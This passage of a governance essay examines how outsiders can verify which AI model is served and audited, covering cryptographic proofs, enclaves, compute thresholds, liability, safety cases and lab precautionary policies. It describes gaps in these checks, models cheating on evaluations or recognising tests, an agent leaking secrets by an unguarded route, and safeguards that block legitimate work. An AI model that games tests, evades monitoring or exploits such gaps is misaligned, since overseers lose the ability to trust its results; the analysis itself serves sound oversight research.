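*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways to govern AI models in use. In September it placed zero-knowledge inference under "requires R&D", meaning that key components are missing and may take 5 to 10 years to develop. The November results probably make that rating too pessimistic for short question-and-answer tests, but it still seems reasonable for agents that work for days. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that the start-up Attestable announced in August that it had made such proofs practical, though Attestable labelled its benchmarks as alpha results and limited them to 16,000 tokens.

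### Is the audited model the one that customers use?

An audit does not protect people if the company then serves a different model. Song lists ways a provider could save money unnoticed, such as sending requests to a smaller model when demand is high, storing the weights at lower precision, or giving the model less time to reason. A safety regulator would also worry that a provider might serve a more capable model than the one it submitted for testing.

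Enclaves allow a simple test for whether a developer has swapped the audited model for another. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the customer's enclave reads the signed audit result from the public log, hashes the model that the developer loads and stops if the hash doesn't match the audited model's. Each answer comes with a signature that ties it to the model, the prompt and the audit score. The developer must serve its customers from sealed hardware, which costs much more than auditing the model there.

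South and colleagues suggest that the provider answer customers immediately and prove an answer later only if somebody challenges it. A provider that had answered with a cheaper model would usually be unable to prove that the audited model wrote the same text. If the provider uses a substitute for 1% of requests and inspectors challenge 300 answers at random, they have about a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Proving 300 answers takes far less computation than proving them all.

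Song's system proves a random sample of the work behind each answer and lets the provider run its ordinary floating-point model. Let σ be the share of the work that a cheating provider fakes, and k the number of random checks. The provider passes them all with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. Song assumes that a determined provider may make up to 2⁶⁴ attempts and wants its overall chance of success to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰, which requires

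2⁶⁴ × (1 − σ)ᵏ ≤ 2⁻⁴⁰.

If σ is 0.5, each check halves the provider's chances of passing with false work, so 104 checks are enough. Song uses 105 in each of three groups, or 315 in all. Catching a provider that fakes only 10% of the work takes 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times the proving effort. Under the default setting, a provider could fake just under half of the computation every time and always pass. This gap matters less when a provider sends a request to a cheaper model, because that makes all of the work false. Song's largest complete proof of this kind was for models of up to 4 billion parameters. He has not yet proved that the fastest version of his system hides everything it should.

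The most important gap for safety is that the first version of Song's system does not cover the output of other models, such as the classifiers that filter dangerous requests. A customer could therefore have a valid proof that the audited model wrote an answer even though the provider had switched off the filter that the auditor tested with it.

An inspector who holds the weights can use methods that need much less computation. *TOPLOC* describes a fingerprint of the numbers that pass through the network, which takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its tests, the fingerprint detected every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms. The inspector has to run the model too, so customers of a closed model cannot use this method, but an evaluator working on the developer's premises could. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes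 a method that does not require the inspector to have the full weights. The prover commits to a run in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values along a path through the network and the weights on that path. zkLLM needs 388 seconds for the same 7-billion-parameter model, but the faster method checks only part of the computation and exposes some of the weights.

Any of these checks also fails whenever the developer legitimately changes its model, since even a small update produces a new hash. A new hash is therefore a useful trigger for the reviews that Brundage and colleagues want after a material change, though it cannot show whether the change was material.

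### Training runs and undeclared chips

States may one day agree to limit the training of powerful models, or at least to tell one another about it. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that current rules based on training compute rely on self-reporting, because nobody has a technical way to verify a training run. Rival states would want to check each other's claims without revealing their own data or weights. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle allow this, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think the proof must add no more than a single-digit percentage to the cost of training.

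Current systems are far too slow to prove every step of a frontier training run. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof of training for models of up to 13 billion parameters. For the operations it covers, a proof for a 512-token sample took between 15.7 and 130.6 seconds, depending on the size of the model. At 130.6 seconds per sample, proving a run of 10 trillion tokens, or about 20 billion samples, would take about 81,000 years of machine time, and a frontier model would be much larger than 13 billion parameters.

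Inspectors would therefore have to choose steps at random. The developer would commit to each step during training, so that it could not invent a history later. If 1% of the steps were false, a random sample of 300 would again have a 95% chance of exposing at least one. At the speed above, proving the 300 steps would take about 11 hours, not counting the time to commit to the weights, which change with every step.

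Sampling can expose false steps in a run that the developer has declared, but not a run it has kept secret. Suppose a state declares a data centre with 100,000 AI chips and proves what they did for 92% of a 90-day period. The unexplained 8% comes to 720,000 chip-days, the equivalent of 8,000 chips running for the whole period. During that time the chips may have been idle or under repair, or they may have been training a secret model. The calculation also assumes that the state has declared all its chips, and it may have others elsewhere.

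Inspectors would need physical evidence to close that gap. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on verifying AI development, lists recomputation, analog sensors, sealed hardware and zero-knowledge proofs among the subjects discussed. In recomputation, a machine that the inspectors trust repeats a random part of the declared work and compares the results. A sensor outside the computers, such as a power meter, might show that chips were busy when they were recorded as idle. Chips are the closest AI equivalent to the centrifuges that nuclear inspectors count, but counting chips shows only how much computing a state could do, not what that computing produced.

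Ansari found that 15 of his 20 mechanisms already rest on commercial products. But he judged that they are ready only if the company running the model cooperates, and that none of the 20 is adequate against a highly capable state. The ratings are his own, although a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. His finding is discouraging for arms-control agreements, because verification is most needed between states that have little trust in each other. It matters less for a domestic regulator, which can also send inspectors and punish a company for obstruction.

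### Flaws in the chips and the proofs

Sealed hardware shifts trust to the chipmaker's keys and software and to the chip's resistance to attack, as Song notes. Researchers have defeated several sealed designs. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that read secrets from patterns in encrypted memory, send malicious interrupts to a sealed virtual machine, or mislead the processor about where its data is stored. Cloud customers mainly fear a dishonest host or a hacker, but in an audit the suspect may own the machine and have months of unsupervised access to it.

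The signature identifies the software and firmware, so users can reject signatures from a version with a known flaw. They may still be unable to tell whether somebody exploited the flaw before it was discovered, and might have to rerun every audit that relied on that version.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on chips from several makers, so that users can choose which to trust. This protects the result but makes the weights more likely to leak. Suppose each of three designs has an independent 5% chance of being broken. If users accept a result only when all three agree, the chance that an attacker could forge it is about 0.01%. But all three chips hold the weights, so the chance that at least one leaks them rises from 5% to 14%. Rival states may also be unable to find a chip that both trust.

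Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust the chipmaker, but programmers can still make mistakes in them. Fast systems do their arithmetic modulo a prime, so numbers that get too large wrap round to zero, like hours on a clock. A cheating prover could supply a false value that satisfies an equation only because of this wrapping. Solberg added limits to rule this out and tested the system by trying to forge proofs. According to Solberg, researchers have checked the mathematics of FlashProve with software that verifies proofs line by line, but have only tested the programs that implement it. A regulator would want outsiders to examine that code before relying on it.

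### What a signature cannot show

Even with flawless hardware, a valid signature proves which test the enclave ran, but not that the test drew out what the model can do. South and colleagues accept that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A chip could have validly signed both of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores. The signed record would have identified the harness, but someone who saw only the lower score would not have learned from it that a higher one existed. Attestation makes a lower bound on capability trustworthy, but it does not narrow the elicitation gap.

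A sealed test may even widen the gap. The auditor has to write the whole test in advance and receives only one total score, so they cannot look at how the model failed, change the prompt or the tools, and try again. An enclave could allow some of this, but the developer reveals more with each transcript the auditor takes out.

Leaving the transcripts inside the enclave is also risky. An enclave that returned only a final time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol would have hidden the cheating that made METR distrust its own estimates. An auditor could reduce this risk by having another model inside the enclave read the transcripts and report the number of suspicious runs, but somebody would have to measure how often that model is wrong.

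A model that recognises a test will also recognise it inside an enclave. Secret prompts keep the test out of the training data, which removes one way for a model to learn what a test looks like, but the prompts themselves can still reveal that the model is being tested.

A regulator that relies on attested tests also has to decide who writes the code that goes into the enclave. A developer that wants a low score can submit a weak harness, and an auditor working alone may not know the best one. The regulator could require the developer to supply the harness it uses for its own best published results, and let the auditor supply the questions and the scoring code. Inspectors could later use the harness's published hash to check the developer's records for whether the developer had submitted an inferior version.

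## Can AI be governed without seeing its capabilities?

Hardware proofs add little to a regulator's evidence about what a model can do. Critics of the observability thesis can reply that regulators often manage without such evidence. Police enforce a speed limit by measuring a car's speed, without needing to know its top speed. Lawmakers could likewise base AI rules on things outsiders can see, such as the size of a training run or the actions of an agent. Where a capability matters, they could require the developer to prove that its model lacks it.

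### Counting computing power

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold ten times higher.

A developer can calculate a training run's total compute from the number of chips and the length of the run, so a compute threshold can apply before anyone has tested the model. One critic of capability-based policies pointed out, in a LessWrong reply to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, that compute thresholds need no complicated testing infrastructure.

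The weakness of training thresholds is that training is no longer the only source of capability. Ansari lists four ways, identified by the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos, to build a frontier model below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, expand a model, or use far more computing power when the model is answering. The last requires no extra training. In Ansari's example, an ability needs 10²⁶ training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴, a tenth of the EU's threshold, if it reasons at length or makes many attempts. In AISI's hacking tests, a larger token budget multiplied the time horizon by seven with no further training.

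Heavy computing costs money each time a model is used, which limits how many people can afford the capabilities that depend on it, though a well-funded attacker still could. Regulators might ask cloud companies to watch for this kind of use, as some researchers have proposed for training. But while training a frontier model involves a large, long contract, its use is spread across many small automated requests. Checking those requests would intrude much further on privacy and would miss anyone running a downloaded model on their own machines.

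Ansari concludes that compute thresholds are useful for identifying models that deserve a closer look but cannot be the whole regime. That seems right, because inspectors still have to verify the declared compute total, and as training methods improve, somebody has to measure what models of a given size can do in order to know where the threshold should be.

### Duties on the developer's organisation

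Lawmakers can also regulate how a developer works. An inspector doesn't need to know what a company's models can do to find out whether it appointed a safety officer, kept its logs and ran the tests it promised.

Some of the best evidence that such duties change behaviour comes from inside Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) tied each level of capability to a set of protections called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky credits the policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. Staff across many departments had to build filters into the products, keep their cost down, handle complaints about false alarms, decide which customers deserved exemptions and make sure partner companies ran the same filters. Karnofsky thinks that without a public goal, some teams would have given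 this work priority and others would not. After Anthropic published a report on these protections, staff who proposed loosening one often heard that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. He also worries that the policy's security standard drew attention to a few prominent measures, such as limits on how much data can leave Anthropic's servers, and away from many small repairs. A rule that names particular measures can have this effect on any company.

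Outsiders can check whether a company meets these duties only if they have access to its internal operations. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of an OpenAI release, calls the claim that the company met its own security standard "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". In *Rational Opacity*, a United Nations University essay, Tshilidzi Marwala argues for process-based rules but still asks for technical audits that regulators are equipped to conduct. Checking compliance is easier than measuring capability, however, because it mostly requires a right of entry and competent staff. A company could still follow every required step and release a model whose dangers its tests had missed.

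### Paying for harm

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its activity causes even if it took all reasonable care. American courts apply this rule to blasting with explosives, so the owner of a damaged house doesn't have to show that the blasting firm was careless.

If the same rule covered frontier AI, outsiders would not need to know beforehand what a model can do, and courts would not have to decide whether the developer had tested it enough. The developer would have a reason to test thoroughly because it would have to pay for any harm caused by capabilities it missed.

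The incentive weakens when the harm exceeds what the company can pay, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and a $200 million safeguard would cut that chance to 0.1%. The safeguard is worth buying because it prevents $900 million of expected damage. But if the developer has only $10 billion to lose, the safeguard saves it just $90 million in expected payments, so it will not buy it. The purchase would make financial sense for the developer only if it had more than $22 billion to lose.

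Compulsory insurance would make more money available to pay for the harm a developer causes, but insurers struggle to price catastrophic AI risk. The international conventions on nuclear accidents make plant operators liable without fault and require them to hold financial cover, but they let states cap that liability, which can leave victims or taxpayers to bear the remaining losses. Courts could instead award extra damages for small accidents that might easily have been much worse, so that a developer pays for the risk while it still can. A judge would have to estimate how much worse the accident could have been, which depends on the model's capabilities.

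Victims also have to trace the harm to a particular model. If a criminal used three chatbots and a textbook to make a poison, most of the evidence would be in the chatbot companies' records. If the criminal ran a downloaded model at home instead, there might be no such records.

### Limiting what a system may touch

In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) proposes limiting what an AI agent can access without first measuring its capabilities, much as an employer can give a new cleaner the key to only one room without testing whether the cleaner could break into the others. In his example, an agent can send email, query a database and browse the web, but a filter checks only its outgoing email for sensitive data. The agent looks up a secret in the database, writes it into a web address and opens the page, leaking the secret by a route that nobody had thought to guard.

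McCann's remedy is to give the agent's programs no means of acting directly. They can only issue requests, such as "open this page", and a single gate checks each request against a list of permissions before carrying it out. Operating systems already handle files this way. A program requests a file, and the system decides whether to open it.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works under similar limits, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). By default, it runs in an isolated container with no network access in the cloud, and on a user's computer it can change files only in its current workspace. OpenAI originally blocked all network access in the cloud version, but relaxed this after users asked to decide for themselves.

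Somebody still has to watch what the agents do. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the break-in at Hugging Face until a week later. The barrier also has to hold, and as with test sandboxes, engineers cannot be sure it will without knowing how capable the agent is.

Harmful actions are also hard to tell from useful ones, because a security engineer and an attacker may run the same network scan. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned Astra's safeguards could mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop long-running tasks, including some unrelated to security.

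McCann deliberately leaves out what a model tells a person. Limits on actions would do nothing about instructions for growing a pathogen, because the reader, not the model, carries them out. They also wouldn't restrain someone who downloads a model's weights and writes their own harness. Such limits therefore suit agents that an accountable company runs on its own servers, but they do much less to prevent the misuse that many capability thresholds are meant to stop.

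### Making ignorance expensive

An ordinary capability rule requires stronger safeguards once somebody shows that the model has a particular capability, while a precautionary trigger requires them unless the developer can rule that capability out.

Suppose the threshold is a 1% success rate at some dangerous task. A developer that tests its model on the task 50 times and sees no success can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 5.8%. This result triggers the safeguards under the precautionary rule but not under the ordinary one. To avoid them under the precautionary rule, the developer needs about 300 attempts without a success. Skimping on tests would therefore save the developer money under the ordinary rule but could cost it money under the precautionary one.

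OpenAI has applied a voluntary version of this since 2025. Its Preparedness Framework has two main levels, High and Critical, and the company has several times treated a model as having reached one of them without being sure that it had.

| Date | Model | Level and subject | What OpenAI knew |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, biology and chemistry | No definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm |
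| August 2025 | GPT-5 thinking | High, biology and chemistry | The same |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | The model had passed all three warning tests, which OpenAI considers insufficient proof |
| August 7, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Possibly Critical, cybersecurity | Strong preliminary results and expert assessments |
| September 1, 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Further evidence that the model met the threshold |

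OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* describes the first of these decisions as "a precautionary approach". Fortune (2025) quotes one of the company's researchers as saying it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. The safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as a model for other developers. OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-5 thinking a few weeks later.

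The Astra case shows most clearly what a precautionary trigger can achieve. OpenAI defines Critical as the ability to find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or to plan and carry out a novel attack given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, reports that the company concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. The company restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required it to slow development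 until the right safeguards were in place.

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the preliminary evidence about Astra, along with the Hugging Face incident, as a reason to strengthen safeguards throughout training. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the threshold, and the company released it two days later with stronger protections. If OpenAI had waited for that finding before strengthening safeguards, it could have gone on developing Astra under weaker controls for another 25 days.

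In the cybersecurity cases, OpenAI became cautious only after its own tests had shown cause for concern. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High based on three tests: professional-level hacking puzzles, attacks on known weaknesses in web applications, and multi-step operations on a simulated network. OpenAI considers success on all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. An earlier model, GPT-5.2-Codex, stayed below High because its attacks were not consistent enough.

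This reasoning assumes that a model with the dangerous ability would pass all three. A model could fail one because of a poor harness or a small token budget, and OpenAI would then wrongly treat it as safe. The company guards against one such error in its biology tests by counting refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it has no equally simple correction for weak elicitation.

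A regulator could avoid relying on a warning test by starting from something visible, such as the size of the training run. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training run was large enough, whatever the tests show. Lawmakers could use the same trigger to require specific safeguards, and exempt developers who show that their models don't need them. Expensive safeguards would then apply to a larger number of harmless models, at least until their developers produced that evidence. A developer could also still run 300 tests with a weak harness and qualify for the exemption because the model failed them, whether or not the tests were any good. Someone would have to judge the quality of the tests before accepting that they rule anything out.

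### The pressure on whoever must declare

Anthropic also acted on a precautionary trigger in May 2025, when it switched on its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large effort that included a randomised controlled trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls the gap between these two positions the "grey zone" and thinks a model could stay in it for a long time.

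A precautionary trigger makes the developer pay for safeguards the whole time its model is in the grey zone. This was practical for ASL-3 but not for the next levels, which Karnofsky says people understood to require protecting the model's weights against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought they had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protections ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it almost as much.

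He says the people assessing the models were under an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't believe this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on February 24, 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, compares the two versions. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections but dropped the implied commitment to pause if it could not keep the risk acceptable. It turned the more demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, on the grounds that a company that slowed down alone would fall behind. It also replaced its two thresholds for automated AI research. The lower one was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote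 researcher. The new threshold is a model that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year.

Anthropic replaced the old commitments with a promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals. Karnofsky expects the reports to be more honest because a finding of high risk no longer triggers a pause. Williams and Freund partly accept this. They think it is better to admit that a commitment is unrealistic than to keep it and argue that each new risk is small. But Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy requires outside review of a report only when a model is extremely capable and the company has significantly redacted the report.

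Critics on LessWrong objected that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky answers that he always saw the policy as a first draft and a route to regulation, with an escape clause in case competitors did not follow. He works for Anthropic and led the rewrite, so he has an interest in defending it. His account of the pressure is more credible than his defence, because that account gives outsiders a reason to doubt the company's judgements about capability.

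A law would solve some of these problems, because the company could not rewrite it and its competitors would face the same costs. But the company would still be tempted to declare a model harmless, especially if the safeguard was expensive. A precautionary law would increase that temptation, because the company would have to clear more models. This is a strong reason to let someone other than the developer decide whether a capability has been ruled out.

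### Safety cases and the people who judge them

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Under such a rule, the developer writes the argument and the regulator withholds permission until satisfied.

For example, a developer might claim that its customers cannot use a model to break into a hospital's network. It could argue that the model lacks the skill, that filters block such requests, or that monitoring would catch an attack in time. It would have to give evidence for each claim it relied on, and the reviewer would look for steps in the argument that do not follow.

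This shifts much of the work to the party that can see the model's capabilities, because a reviewer can reject an unsupported argument without finding out what the model can do. In the inspection example, a breach was worth 10 and inspectors caught only 15% of breaches, so the fine had to exceed 67. If reviewers could spot an unsupported safety case 60% of the time, a fine of about 17 would be enough.

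Rost gives the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of AI medical devices as a case where this works. Makers must provide evidence, which any qualified person can review, that a device is safe and effective. By early 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,250 such devices, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Most do a narrow task, such as looking for a particular feature in a scan, and reviewers can still judge how well they perform. The agency had authorised no generative AI device, and Rost suggests that the first ones may test the limits of this form of regulation.

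The main objection is that an outsider must still be able to judge the evidence. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 is an example of outside review. It isn't quite a safety case, since Karnofsky says a Risk Report only has to describe the level of risk, whether high or low. But this one argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, and an outsider examined the argument.

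METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic's models had reached the ceiling of most of its autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even if all 16 had chosen it, the true chance could still have been 40%.

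Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. One never answered the question directly, though Anthropic had reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. According to its opening line, the survey would help rule the next safety level in or out, and a table heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might have nudged staff towards lower answers.

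METR needed no tests of its own to find these flaws, which supports the argument for safety cases. But it still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence from outside the report. It had measured the model itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating research. METR says that without this evidence it would probably have disagreed and asked for much more information. A regulator deciding before release would not have had the evidence from public use. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it did not, and it made no redactions.

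A regulator in METR's position could have refused permission until the developer produced better evidence. Putting the burden of proof on the developer lets the regulator act on its doubts without resolving them. But if no available test can resolve those doubts, a strict regulator would block every sufficiently capable model, and a lenient one would accept surveys as evidence.

### Is the question answerable at all?

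McCann offers a mathematical reason for governing actions instead of behaviour. By Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what a program does rather than how its code is written, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. McCann treats compliance of a program's effects with a policy as such a property, so no algorithm can check compliance in general.

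Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program would ever send a secret file to an outsider. For any program P that sends nothing, we could write a new program that runs P to the end and then sends the file. The new program sends the file only if P eventually stops. The checker would therefore reveal whether P stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

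The theorem rules out a checker that is always right about every program, but it does not imply that any particular program is impossible to assess. Anyone can see that a program whose only instruction is "print hello" will not send a file. A regulator asks about one model in a stated set-up, and can accept a small, stated chance of error.

The proof also depends on programs that can run forever with unlimited memory. An agent with a fixed token budget has to stop, so in principle an evaluator could check everything it might do. McCann points out that in practice there are far too many cases, roughly M^(NK) for N tools with M settings each over K steps. Ten tools with ten settings each, over 20 steps, would give 10²⁰⁰ combinations. But the obstacle is the amount of computation, which evaluators can reduce by sampling, restricting what the agent can do, or studying how the model works.

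Rice's theorem also applies to the software that flies aircraft, which engineers certify by restricting how programmers write it, testing it heavily and accepting a small remaining risk. Language models are much harder to certify because nobody wrote their behaviour line by line, and they respond to any text a user can type. McCann accepts that several imperfect safeguards together can be safe enough for many uses. He wants a gate on actions where a single failure would be severe, but adds that a gate with a bad policy will reliably enforce that policy.

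The cryptographic work on planted backdoors is a more serious warning than Rice's theorem, but it concerns deliberately hidden behaviour. How well evaluators can assess an ordinary frontier model is an empirical question, and auditing games are one way to answer it.
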